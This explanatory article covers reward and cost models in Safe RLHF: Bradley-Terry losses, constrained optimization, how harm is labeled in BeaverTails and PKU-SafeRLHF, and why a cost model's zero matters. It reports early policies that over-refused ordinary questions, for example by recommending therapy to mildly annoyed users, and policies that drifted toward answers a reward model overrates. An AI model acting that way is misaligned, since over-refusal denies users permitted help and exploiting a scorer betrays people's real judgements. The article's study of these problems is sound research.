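# Cost models and reward models in safe reinforcement learning from human feedback

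## Reward models, cost models and the training they serve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers. People cannot judge every answer generated during training, so developers first train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how people would judge an answer. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. Developers then train the language model to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

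A cost model has the same form as a reward model, but its score measures harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (2023) trained a reward model on helpfulness alone and a separate cost model on harmfulness. They then fine-tuned a language model to maximize reward while keeping average cost below a set limit. They describe this as the first combination of RLHF with safe reinforcement learning, an older field that treats safety requirements as limits on behavior.

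### Ordinary RLHF in three steps

Safe RLHF modifies a training method that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They applied it to GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models.

The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. *Safe RLHF* (2024), the slides for a conference presentation of the Peking University work, gives the example of a request for three tips on staying healthy, answered with advice about diet, exercise and sleep. One copy of the resulting model becomes the policy, the language model that the rest of the training changes. It is called a policy because it acts as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Another copy stays frozen as the reference model.

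Next comes the reward model. Contractors saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, that is, two answers to one prompt with a judgement of which is better, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. Turning these comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and most work in the field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

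P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, and R(x, y) is the score the reward model gives to answer y. The left side is the probability that a rater ranks y₁ above y₂. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of being ranked higher. If y₁ scores one point more than y₂, its chance is 73 percent, and if it scores two points more, its chance is 88 percent.

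To fit the network, developers choose its parameters so that the rankings people actually gave come out as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing the loss

L = −E[log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))]

where y₁ is now the answer that the rater put first and E is the average over all pairs in the dataset. A pair that the network already scores two points apart in the right order adds only 0.13 to the loss. The same gap in the wrong order adds 2.13, and training moves the scores accordingly.

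Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score would leave each probability, and therefore the loss, unchanged. A reward model trained this way has no natural zero, so Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. Their reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied the training data 72.4 percent of the time, and the choices of other labelers 69.6 percent of the time. The labelers agreed with each other at about the same rate, 72.6 percent, so the data had little more for a network to learn.

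In the last step the policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The usual algorithm in this period was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes the adjustment in small, restrained steps. The quantity it maximizes is the score minus a charge:

R(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

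Here, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model assigns to it. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model receives a penalty of 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which gives the KL penalty its name.

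The KL penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy trained hard to score well can drift towards answers that the model rates highly and people do not. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested for this drift by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one reward model and checked them with the other. The two agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. Because β was 0.001 and the KL divergence usually stayed under 100, the penalty rarely reached 0.1 points, and the researchers suspected that it was unnecessary.

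### One score for two aims

In ordinary RLHF, one reward model score usually covers both helpfulness and safety, whereas Safe RLHF uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for safety. OpenAI's contractors gave priority to helpfulness when they ranked training answers, but they also took account of untruthful, biased or toxic output, so a single ranking, and the score learned from it, reflected both. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues put truthfulness and harmlessness first because that was what they cared about. They left the design of a training signal that would handle the conflict between these aims and helpfulness to future work.

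Bai and colleagues deliberately trained a single reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but they collected the data for each separately. In one task, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful answer, which was then counted as the worse one in training. The first batch of data from both tasks contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Reward models for helpfulness alone also existed at the time, since *Constitutional AI*, also published in 2022, began from assistants trained only on helpfulness data. That paper reserves the label "HH" for models trained on both kinds of data.

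Collecting helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately let the Anthropic team measure how much the two aims conflict. They trained scorers on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness data in steps of 10 percent, holding the total number of comparisons fixed. A scorer trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other, which means it had learned a systematic preference that was wrong there. For example, a scorer trained only on comparisons in which people preferred the fuller answer will also rank a fuller answer to a dangerous request above a refusal.

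Training on both kinds of data fixed the scorer, but the problem returned during reinforcement learning. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who had expressed mild displeasure. This resembles over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it looks dangerous. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. A policy can score very well on hostile prompts with little more than "I can't answer that", which takes much less skill than a useful answer.

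A single score may still work, since part of the problem came from how the data was collected. Crowdworkers always continued the conversation from the more harmful answer, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a bad request. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly helped. Larger scorers were also less sensitive to how the data was weighted. When the team multiplied the weight on the harmlessness data by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent in a scorer with 13 million parameters and by 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion. The experiments do establish that the balance between the aims depended on choices about data and weights whose effect on behavior was hard to foresee. The paper also says that "in many cases harmlessness acts as a constraint on helpfulness", although its training method contains no constraint.

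### Two scores for one pair of answers

Dai and colleagues applied the constraint literally and split the score into a reward and a cost. Their standard example is a user who asks for help becoming a serial killer. In answer A, the assistant refuses and explains that it does not advise on illegal activities. In answer B, it complies, starting with remarks about careful planning and patience.

Raters rank B above A for helpfulness, because it does what the user asked in an orderly way, but rank A above B for harmlessness. They also give each answer a safety label, +1 if it is harmful and −1 if it is not, without comparing it with the other answer. B gets +1 and A gets −1. A single overall ranking, as in ordinary RLHF, would put A, the refusal, first and leave no record that B was more helpful.

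The word "winning" has a different meaning in each dataset, which can mislead a reader of the paper or its code. The "winning" answer is the more helpful one in the helpfulness data but the more *harmful* one in the harmlessness data. The pair about the serial killer therefore appears in the same order in both, with B first. The Bradley-Terry loss produces a score that rises with helpfulness when applied to the first dataset and with harm when applied to the second, where the loss also includes a term that uses the safety labels.

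The cost model that results differs from a standard preference reward model in four ways.

| | Reward model in ordinary RLHF | Cost model in Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| What raters judge | Which answer is better overall | Which answer is more harmful, and whether each answer is harmful on its own |
| Bad direction | Down | Up |
| Meaning of zero | None, beyond a convention that developers choose | The intended boundary between safe and unsafe answers |
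| Use in training | Training maximizes the score | Training keeps the average score under a limit |

The reward model in Safe RLHF belongs in the left-hand column except for the first row, where raters judge helpfulness alone.

The last two rows depend on each other. A limit is of little use on a scale without a fixed zero, and comparisons cannot fix one. Raters can rank two polite refusals by harmlessness, and they can rank two sets of instructions for murder, but neither ranking shows that the refusals are acceptable and the instructions are not. The safety labels provide that information. In the example, they place B above zero and A below it. Developers can then choose a cost threshold, τ, and require the policy's average cost to stay at or below it.

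With a limit on average cost, a policy that is already within the limit gains nothing from further caution and can improve only by being more helpful. If training instead uses a single score that mixes helpfulness and safety, a still safer refusal always raises the score a little, which is how the early Anthropic policies came to recommend therapy to mildly annoyed users.

### Where the word "cost" comes from

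The terms "reward" and "cost" come from control theory and are older than language models. A Markov decision process describes a person or machine acting step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. The solution is a policy that collects the most reward on average. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) covers controllers with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimizes one cost while keeping the others within fixed bounds.

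Reinforcement learning usually maximizes a reward, so researchers there kept the word "cost" for the bounded quantities. With one such quantity the problem reads:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ τ

J_R(π) is the average total reward that policy π collects, and J_C(π) is the average total cost it incurs. A policy is ruled out if J_C(π) exceeds the limit, however much reward it collects. The general form allows any number of costs, each with its own limit.

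In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this as the standard way to express safety requirements for learning agents. They had two objections to the alternative, which is to put safety into the reward as a fixed penalty. First, a designer usually knows what level of safety is acceptable but can't work out which penalty will produce it before running the training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty doesn't guarantee safety during training, even if it eventually produces a safe agent.

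OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post published with the paper, illustrates the first objection with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be profitable. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) makes the same argument about a heating system, where a designer can state thermal comfort more easily as a constraint than as part of a reward.

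Ray and colleagues added that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes a system usefully safer. They also expected costs to transfer between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against hitting people applies no matter what a robot is building.

Critics objected that someone still has to write the cost function, and that a badly written one leaves the agent unsafe, so constraints might only move the difficulty from one function to another. Ray and colleagues answered that people's judgements can train a cost function just as they can train a reward function. This was still a proposal in 2019, when OpenAI listed combining constraints with human preferences as an open problem. Safe RLHF attempts that combination for language models, but it answers the critics only to the extent that the learned cost is accurate.

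Only part of the original case applies to language models. The worry about safety during training came from robots that might hit someone while they were still learning. A language model whose text goes only to a scoring network poses much less of that danger, so the main argument for Safe RLHF is the objection about choosing the penalty. The mathematics is also simpler. In the setup of Ouyang and colleagues, each episode consists of one prompt and one answer. With no later steps to add up, J_C(π) is the average cost score over prompts and the policy's answers.

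However, the limit is harder to interpret when the cost is learned. In Safety Gym, the set of simulated robot tasks that accompanied the 2019 paper, the default cost is 1 when the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so a limit of 25 means at most 25 unsafe steps per episode on average. A learned cost score is not a count, so an average of −2 does not correspond to any particular number of harmful answers, and many mild answers can offset a few very harmful ones in the average. The practical meaning of a limit on that average depends first on where raters draw the line between harmful and harmless answers.

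## How people label harm separately from helpfulness

For Safe RLHF, raters separated harm from helpfulness with a procedure from a sister project at the same university. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of questions that people wrote to provoke bad answers. In its first release, Alpaca-7B, a small open model, answered each question several times at a setting that varied its answers. The full release covers 16,851 questions and 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs. On average, about three raters labeled each pair, and 55 percent of their labels were "unsafe".

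### One set of answers, two datasets

Labeling has two stages. In the first, a rater sees one question with one answer and checks the pair against 14 categories of harm: hate speech and offensive language; discrimination and stereotypes; violence and incitement; financial crime and theft; privacy violations; drugs, weapons and banned substances; non-violent unethical behavior; sexually explicit content; controversial topics and politics; misinformation about ethics, law and safety; terrorism and organized crime; self-harm; animal abuse; and child abuse. The rater labels the pair "safe" only if it falls into none of these categories.

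Raters judge each question and answer together for harm. A pair counts as safe if the question is dangerous but the answer removes the danger. If a user makes an antisemitic claim and the model replies "I agree!", the pair is unsafe, even though the reply contains no offensive words.

In the second stage, a rater sees several answers to one question, with their safety labels, and ranks them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Under the guide, raters set aside safety, law and morality when ranking helpfulness, because "what is important is to get the job done". If the user wants a plan for a crime, the more detailed and workable plan ranks higher. For harmlessness, every safe answer must rank above every unsafe one. Among safe answers, a bare refusal ranks below a refusal that adds advice, facts or legal grounds. Raters who think a safety label is wrong can flag it for the research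 team.

Dai and colleagues used the same procedure with three to six answers per prompt, which gives between 3 and 15 pairs. As a constructed example, suppose a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Answer A gives a plan, B only refuses, and C refuses, explains the law and mentions food banks. Under the rules above, the helpfulness ranking is A, C, B, and the harmlessness ranking, safest first, is C, B, A. The rankings turn into these records:

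| Pair | Helpfulness data (more helpful first) | Harm data (more harmful first) | Safety labels, in the harm data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, B | A, B | A +1, B −1 |
| A and C | A, C | A, C | A +1, C −1 |
| B and C | C, B | B, C | B −1, C −1 |

In the last row, B comes first in the harm data because it is the worse of two refusals, although both are labeled safe.

The researchers first had raters assess safety and rank the answers in one pass, but split the work into two stages after rejecting every batch from the first two weeks. A ranking is unreliable if the safety judgement behind it is wrong, so the researchers had to discard much of the data. Raters and researchers disagreed about sensitive topics such as gun control and marijuana legalization, and about whether a false answer is also harmful. The later guide counts a false answer as harmful only if the falsehood bears on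 safety, law or morality. For example, an answer that places a Ukrainian election on January 6, 2021 is wrong but safe, while one that approves of eating 4,000 milligrams of salt is unsafe. Splitting the safety judgement into 14 smaller ones raised agreement in quality checks by about 15 percent.

### Whether separate labels are more consistent

To test the effect of separating the two judgements, Dai and colleagues took the answers from their first round of training and asked raters for a single overall preference instead. Raters agreed on 61.65 percent of these combined judgements. When they judged the two qualities separately, they agreed 69.00 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety. Random choices between two answers would agree half the time, so agreement was about 12 points above chance for the combined judgements, 19 for helpfulness and 17 for safety.

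The researchers also checked samples of the raters' work against their own judgement. Their approval rate was at least 90 percent for separate labels and below 80 percent for combined ones. The first figure is high partly because the researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90 percent of the sample. Practice also helped. During the BeaverTails work, agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70 percent to about 90 percent over two months, although much of that gain came from switching to two stages.

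Agreement among raters and approval by the researchers both measure consistency. Raters can agree because they share a mistake, and approval shows only that their judgments match the researchers'. The hiring process also selected for this match, since candidates had to agree with at least 90 percent of the researchers' answer key. About 70 of roughly 200 candidates passed.

The full BeaverTails release also makes the advantage of separate rankings look less secure. Ji and colleagues report agreement of 62.39 percent on helpfulness and 60.91 percent on harmlessness in that release, about the same as Dai and colleagues found for combined preferences. The two sets of results come from different data, so they do not refute the original comparison, but the gain from separation is about the same size as the variation between labeling efforts.

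Agreement on the safety label was 81.68 percent, compared with about 51 percent expected by chance. This is much higher than the 60.91 percent agreement on which of two answers was more harmful, so raters can evidently judge whether an answer is harmful more reliably than which of two is worse. Agreement is probably below 60.91 percent when both answers are safe or both are unsafe, because that figure also includes pairs with one of each, whose order the rules already determine.

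Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether separate labels produce better models. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, they collected combined and separate preferences for the same answers, fine-tuned three small Alpaca models on each kind, and measured how often each fine-tuned model beat its original version. Win rates were higher with separate labels than with combined ones, by 3 to 6 percentage points for helpfulness and 0.4 to 5.7 points for harmlessness. However, the models with combined labels were trained with ordinary RLHF and the others with Safe RLHF, so the training method may explain some or all of the difference.

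### How closely the two judgements move together

If raters follow the BeaverTails guide, their helpfulness rankings should be largely unrelated to harm. Ji and colleagues checked this by training a reward model on those rankings and plotting its scores for safe and unsafe answers. They concluded that the reward was "not significantly correlated" with the safety label, while the cost model's scores clearly separated the two groups.

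This is fairly weak evidence of independence. The plots pool answers to different questions, but the reward model learned only from comparisons between answers to the same question, which don't determine how its scores for one question should compare with its scores for another. The pooled result could also hide two opposite tendencies. When one answer complies with a dangerous request and the other refuses, the two rankings should disagree, as in the serial killer example. When both answers refuse, the fuller refusal should rank higher in both.

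In later data, raters sometimes prefer the same answer for both helpfulness and harmlessness, even when the other answer complies with a harmful request. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji and colleagues show the labels for two answers to a user who asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer describes a method. The other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer, and it ranks higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Under the BeaverTails rule, the answer describing a method should have ranked higher on helpfulness. The raters may have let their view of harm influence the ranking, or they may have thought that a lawyer would serve the user better. In a second example, about hacking a government database, both answers comply, and the more helpful one is also the more harmful. Two examples can't show how often either pattern occurs, but they show that asking about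 helpfulness and harm separately doesn't guarantee independent judgements.

The instructions to raters matter because the reward model learns to score highly whatever raters prefer. If raters do ignore harm, it learns to score a workable crime plan above a refusal, as Anthropic's helpfulness-only scorers did. *BeaverTails* cites detailed instructions for making methamphetamine as its example of a helpful but extremely harmful answer. Training on this reward alone would push the policy towards complying with dangerous requests, so the cost model has to provide all the restraint. A reward model trained on preferences that combine helpfulness and harmlessness would give some protection where the cost model misses a harm.

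Labeling harm separately gives developers a helpfulness score that doesn't drop just because a good answer touches on a dangerous subject. They can also change the safety limit without collecting new helpfulness rankings. They lose part of the first benefit if raters sometimes let harm affect their helpfulness rankings, because a harmful answer then gets a lower reward as well as a cost, which penalizes the policy twice for the same harm.

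### From a yes-or-no label to degrees of harm

The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset adds a severity level to each unsafe answer, because a yes-or-no label puts a list of swear words in the same class as bomb-making instructions. The number of harm categories an answer falls into can't replace a severity level, since an answer in several categories may be less dangerous than an answer in one. The dataset covers 265,000 question-answer pairs and 19 harm categories, including copyright, human trafficking and environmental damage.

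| Level | Extent of the harm | Response it calls for | Example from the privacy category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social effect, with no law broken | Simple personal measures | Accidentally revealing a friend's contact details |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly death, and possibly a crime | Government or professional help | Disclosing health or financial records without permission |
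| Severe | Large-scale damage to groups | National or international resources | Leaking millions of ID numbers or health records |

These definitions are hard to apply consistently. One example in the raters' guide is a plan to lure a schoolmate into an alley and beat him with an iron rod. The researchers class it as minor because the injuries are unlikely to threaten his life, although their definition of minor harm excludes illegal acts. A classifier they trained on the labels separated safe from unsafe answers with 93 percent accuracy, but it identified only 47 percent of the answers at the lowest severity level, compared with 85 percent at the middle one.

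The cost model's loss uses the yes-or-no harm label and the harmlessness ranking, but not the severity levels. The levels affect the model only if they influence how raters rank responses.

For this dataset, Ji and colleagues also used GPT-4 in the labeling, because human raters remained inconsistent even after extensive training. GPT-4 suggested a label with an analysis, and the human rater made the decision. GPT-4 then inspected a fifth of the finished work, and batches that scored below 80 percent went back for relabeling. Human inspectors and researchers checked further samples. GPT-4's labels matched the researchers' 86.2 percent of the time, slightly more often than the crowdworkers' labels did, at 83.8 percent. One weakness of this process is that a consistent error by GPT-4 could influence the rater's decision and then pass GPT-4's own inspection.

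Raters find it even harder to agree about images. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) built BeaverTails-V, a dataset for models that answer questions about pictures, with about 32,000 prompts and 20 categories of harm. They found that direct safe-or-unsafe labels were inconsistent because raters looked at different parts of the same image. To reduce the inconsistency, they used the minor, moderate and severe levels of harm, and scored the safety of answers from −3 to 3. More negative scores indicate greater harm, a bare refusal gets 0, and positive scores go to refusals that explain the danger or suggest a better course.

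The levels seem to carry useful information. The researchers trained two versions of a guard model, a classifier that screens questions and answers for harm. The version trained on levels was right 85 percent of the time and wrongly flagged 20 percent of safe material. The version trained on yes-or-no labels was right 78 percent of the time and wrongly flagged 47 percent. Both were scored against the dataset's own labels, so the results show that levels are easier to learn from, but not whether the levels match what other people would call harmful.

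Ji and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that OpenAI's GPT-4o matches human annotators in accuracy and consistency. Their instructions for an AI judge include a helpfulness scale from 0 to 3 alongside the safety scale. A bare refusal gets 0 on both scales, while a refusal with reasons and alternatives can gain points on both, so the instructions tend to make the two scores rise together among refusals. An AI judge can apply such rules consistently to thousands of answers, but this consistency is even weaker evidence of correctness than agreement between people, because one model is applying the same instructions each time.

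### Whose idea of harm the labels record

All these methods assume that raters can decide whether an answer is harmful, but people in different places would decide differently. The BeaverTails guide's category for violence and crime includes encouraging people to join demonstrations. In PKU-SafeRLHF, organizing an unauthorized medium-sized protest and expressing a wish to overthrow the government without acting on it both count as moderate harms. Many raters elsewhere would regard some of this as legitimate political activity. The BeaverTails guide also treats strong opinions on divisive subjects, such as the US president and eating dog meat, as unsafe. Ji and colleagues acknowledge in *BeaverTails* that their raters' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the preferences in the data.

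Another difficulty is that raters see the user's question but not the reason for it. In the PKU-SafeRLHF guide, an answer that lists profane words is unsafe, even though the list would be useful to someone building a language filter or learning English. The BeaverTails guide handles one such case by assuming the worst. Under its rule, a model should refuse to give out a relative's private details because it cannot know who the user's relatives are.

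Many questions in PKU-SafeRLHF include a motive, which avoids the problem. The researchers had a language model invent a background for existing questions to make them longer and more varied. In one example, a user who asks how to make poison says he is fed up with his boss and wants to kill him. Such a question is easy to label, but a cost model learns little from it about requests that could be innocent.

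Data designers deal with disagreement by dividing harm into categories, collecting more than one judgement per answer and asking raters how confident they are. The PKU-SafeRLHF guide also lets raters withdraw questions that come down to personal taste or need expert knowledge. Recruiting a wider range of people would address the cultural objection more directly, and the BeaverTails team planned to do this through the online labor platforms Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Dai and colleagues had considered the same platforms but chose a local firm because they wanted closer oversight.

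Closer oversight makes labels more consistent by bringing raters into line with the researchers. Dai and colleagues set the approval threshold at 90 percent partly because insisting on full agreement could add the research team's own biases. A more varied group of raters would represent more people but would probably agree less often, and the cost model would still have to reduce the raters' judgements to one number per answer. A developer who disagreed with the raters about protest, for instance, could not correct that by changing the cost threshold, because the same threshold also applies to answers about poison and fraud.

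## How a cost model is trained and why its zero matters

A cost model is trained to give each answer one number that fits both the harm rankings and the safety labels. The loss function combines the two, and its form determines whether a cost of zero falls where raters would draw the line between safe and unsafe.

### A language model with a single output

Dai and colleagues built their cost model from LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with seven billion parameters. The model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and its last layer uses that list to score every word or word fragment that could come next. They replaced this last layer with one that returns a single number. Training started with random parameters in the new layer and LLaMA's parameters in the rest of the network.

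The researchers built the reward model in the same way from a separate copy of LLaMA-7B, so the two models differ only in their training data and loss. Each is as large as the policy whose outputs it scores. The cost model already has a usable representation of a text's meaning from pretraining, so it only has to learn from the labels which texts people consider harmful.

Training goes through the data twice and limits each text to 512 tokens (words or word fragments). Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of three rounds, on answers from the latest policy, so that each model learned from the kind of text it would score. The group also published a cost model, which its model card, PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, describes as a LLaMA network fine-tuned on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset.

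Dai and colleagues used one number for all 14 categories of harm, but a network could just as easily return one number per category, each with its own limit.

### The loss for one pair

The harm data lists the more harmful answer of each pair first. Call it y₁ and the other answer y₂, and let s be an answer's safety label, +1 for harmful and −1 for safe. Dai and colleagues minimize

L_C = −E[log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂))] − E[log σ(s₁C(x, y₁)) + log σ(s₂C(x, y₂))]

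where C(x, y) is the cost of answer y to prompt x and E is again the average over all pairs. The first expectation is the ranking term, which is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The second expectation is the safety term, which has one part for each answer. The product sC is positive whenever a score lies on the correct side of zero, and the loss falls as that product grows. A safe answer adds 0.31 to the loss at a cost of −1, 0.69 at zero and 1.31 at +1.

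Suppose a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the network gives a workable plan a cost of 1.5 and a refusal a cost of −1.0. The gap is 2.5, so the ranking term is −log σ(2.5), or 0.08. The safety term adds 0.20 for the plan and 0.31 for the refusal, for a total loss of 0.59. Both scores are on the correct side of zero, but moving them further apart would still lower the loss a little.

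The two terms are compatible when both answers have the same label. If a bare refusal scores −1 and a refusal that explains the law scores −2, the order matches the harm ranking and both scores are below zero. The ranking adds information in pairs like this. When one answer is harmful and the other is safe, the labels already imply the order.

In practice, Dai and colleagues added a small penalty proportional to the square of each score, to stabilize training and help the model generalize. Its coefficient was 0 in the first round and 0.01 in the later two. The penalty stops scores from growing indefinitely, which the safety term would otherwise slightly encourage.

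### The imagined borderline answer

The safety term looks like a separate classification task attached to a ranking model, but Dai and colleagues show that it follows from the same Bradley-Terry assumption. They imagine, for each prompt, an answer y₀ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and they define its cost as zero. A harmful label then amounts to a judgement that the answer is more harmful than y₀. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that judgement is

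P(y ≻ y₀ | x) = σ(C(x, y) − C(x, y₀)) = σ(C(x, y))

where ≻ means "ranks as more harmful than". A safe label amounts to the opposite judgement, with probability σ(−C(x, y)). Both cases reduce to σ(sC), which is the expression inside the safety term. Nobody has to write the borderline answer or know what it would contain, because only its score enters the formula.

This means costs can be roughly interpreted as probabilities. A cost of 1.5 corresponds to an 82 percent chance that a rater would call the answer harmful, and a cost of −1.0 to a 27 percent chance. These figures are approximate because the ranking term also moves the scores.

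The borderline answer also gives different prompts a common reference point. Raters never compare an answer about theft with an answer about poison, but in effect they compare each with a borderline answer, and all borderline answers score zero. Whether zero represents the same degree of harm across subjects depends on how consistently raters apply the labels.

### What an offset does to a limit

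Without the safety term, a cost model would have no natural zero, like the reward model in ordinary RLHF, and its scores could shift by a different amount for each prompt. Let f(x) be any amount that depends on the prompt but not on the answer, and replace every cost C(x, y) with C(x, y) + f(x). Each comparison involves two answers to one prompt, so f(x) cancels:

[C(x, y₁) + f(x)] − [C(x, y₂) + f(x)] = C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)

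The ranking loss is therefore the same for the original and shifted costs, even if the shift is +3 for one prompt and −50 for another.

The total loss can, because the labels enter it. The table shows the grocery-store pair with its original costs and with two shifts.

| Cost of the plan | Cost of the refusal | Ranking term | Safety term, plan | Safety term, refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
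| 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 2.13 | 2.22 |
| −1.5 | −4.0 | 0.08 | 1.70 | 0.02 | 1.80 |

With the ranking term alone, all three rows would be equally good. The safety term penalizes the upward shift for putting the refusal above zero, and the downward shift for putting the plan below zero.

An offset would be harmless if developers used the cost only as a penalty with a fixed weight. For a given penalty weight λ, training with a KL penalty of strength β has a known best policy:

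π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp[(R(x, y) − λC(x, y)) / β] / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the cost multiplies both Z(x) and the exponential for every answer to that prompt by exp(−λf(x)/β), so the probabilities stay the same. This is why ordinary RLHF works with a reward model that has no natural zero.

A limit on average cost removes that protection. Suppose the reference model writes the plan and the refusal equally often, the two have equal rewards, and λ and β are both 1. The best policy then writes the plan 7.6 percent of the time, whether the plan and the refusal have costs of 1.5 and −1.0 or 4.5 and 2.0. Its average cost is −0.81 with the first pair and 2.19 with the second, so the same policy meets a limit of zero only with the first pair.

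In the failing case, no mixture of the two answers could satisfy the limit, because even the refusal has a cost of 2.0. An algorithm that raises the penalty until the policy complies would keep raising it, and helpfulness would eventually have almost no influence on the policy. The opposite error is harder to notice, because with costs of −1.5 and −4.0, a policy that always wrote the plan would satisfy the limit and the penalty would never take effect.

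An offset does less harm to a limit on average cost than this example suggests. Even if the offset f(x) differs between prompts, it changes every policy's average cost by the same amount, the average of f(x) over the prompts. A developer who knew that amount could restore the intended limit by adding it to the cost threshold, and this single correction would work as long as the mix of prompts stayed the same. Suppose the offset is +2 for cooking questions and −2 for questions about weapons. In an even mix the two cancel, but if weapons questions make up 80 percent of the prompts, every policy appears 1.2 points safer than it is. A single correction is also not enough if the limit applies to each answer separately, because each prompt then needs its own correct zero.

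### Ranking without safety labels

Later work changed each part of the loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) drops the safety labels and keeps only the ranking term. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) keeps the labels and drops the ranking term. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) keeps both but changes how the labels enter the loss. It deals mainly with control problems such as robot navigation.

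| | Harm rankings | Safety labels | What determines the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The labels, at a score of zero |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Yes | No | Nothing in the loss |
| Pandit and colleagues | No | Yes | The labels, at a score of 0.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with an added margin | The labels, at zero, with unsafe cases pushed well above it |

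Chittepu and colleagues describe the safety term as an addition that would "artificially inflate" the cost of harmful answers and deflate that of harmless ones. The term does widen the gap between the two groups, but it is also the only part of the loss that sets the boundary between them. Their method, HC-RLHF, still depends on a boundary because it trains the policy under a numerical cost threshold. It then releases the policy only if it passes a statistical test on separate data. The researchers tried thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, and their plots mark zero as the line above which the cost model classifies an answer as harmful.

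With a ranking loss, where zero falls depends on incidental features of training. The output layer's initial values determine the starting scores. Each comparison then pushes one answer's score up and the other's down by equal amounts, so if the network could adjust every score independently, the average score for a prompt would stay where it began. A penalty on squared scores, like the one Dai and colleagues used, would pull that average towards zero. Either way, zero would tend to fall near the middle of the answers that raters compared. If both answers to a prompt were bomb-making instructions, the less detailed set could easily score below zero.

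In practice the result may be better than this. A network shares its parameters across prompts, so it can learn that refusals generally rank as less harmful and score them low on every prompt. Chittepu and colleagues trained on preference data from the BeaverTails team, whose labels were split fairly evenly between safe and unsafe, so the middle of the range of scores may lie close to the boundary raters would draw. That match would depend on the dataset's balance, and might not hold if the data were mostly safe or mostly harmful.

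Despite this objection, the statistical guarantee still holds in a narrow form, because it concerns the average score from a particular cost model on a particular distribution of prompts, and a statement about that average can be true wherever zero lies. A threshold of −12 is also stricter than −4 under the same cost model. But the ranking loss doesn't justify treating zero as the point where harm starts, so a policy that meets the limit may still be harmful by the raters' own standard. Labels on a modest sample of answers would be enough to measure the offset for the average score and correct the threshold.

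The experiments also provide little evidence about the cost model of Dai and colleagues, because Chittepu and colleagues used the same scorer, trained only on rankings, for both HC-RLHF and the Safe RLHF runs they compared it with. The comparison therefore tests the constraint but not the value of safety labels.

### Safety labels without ranking
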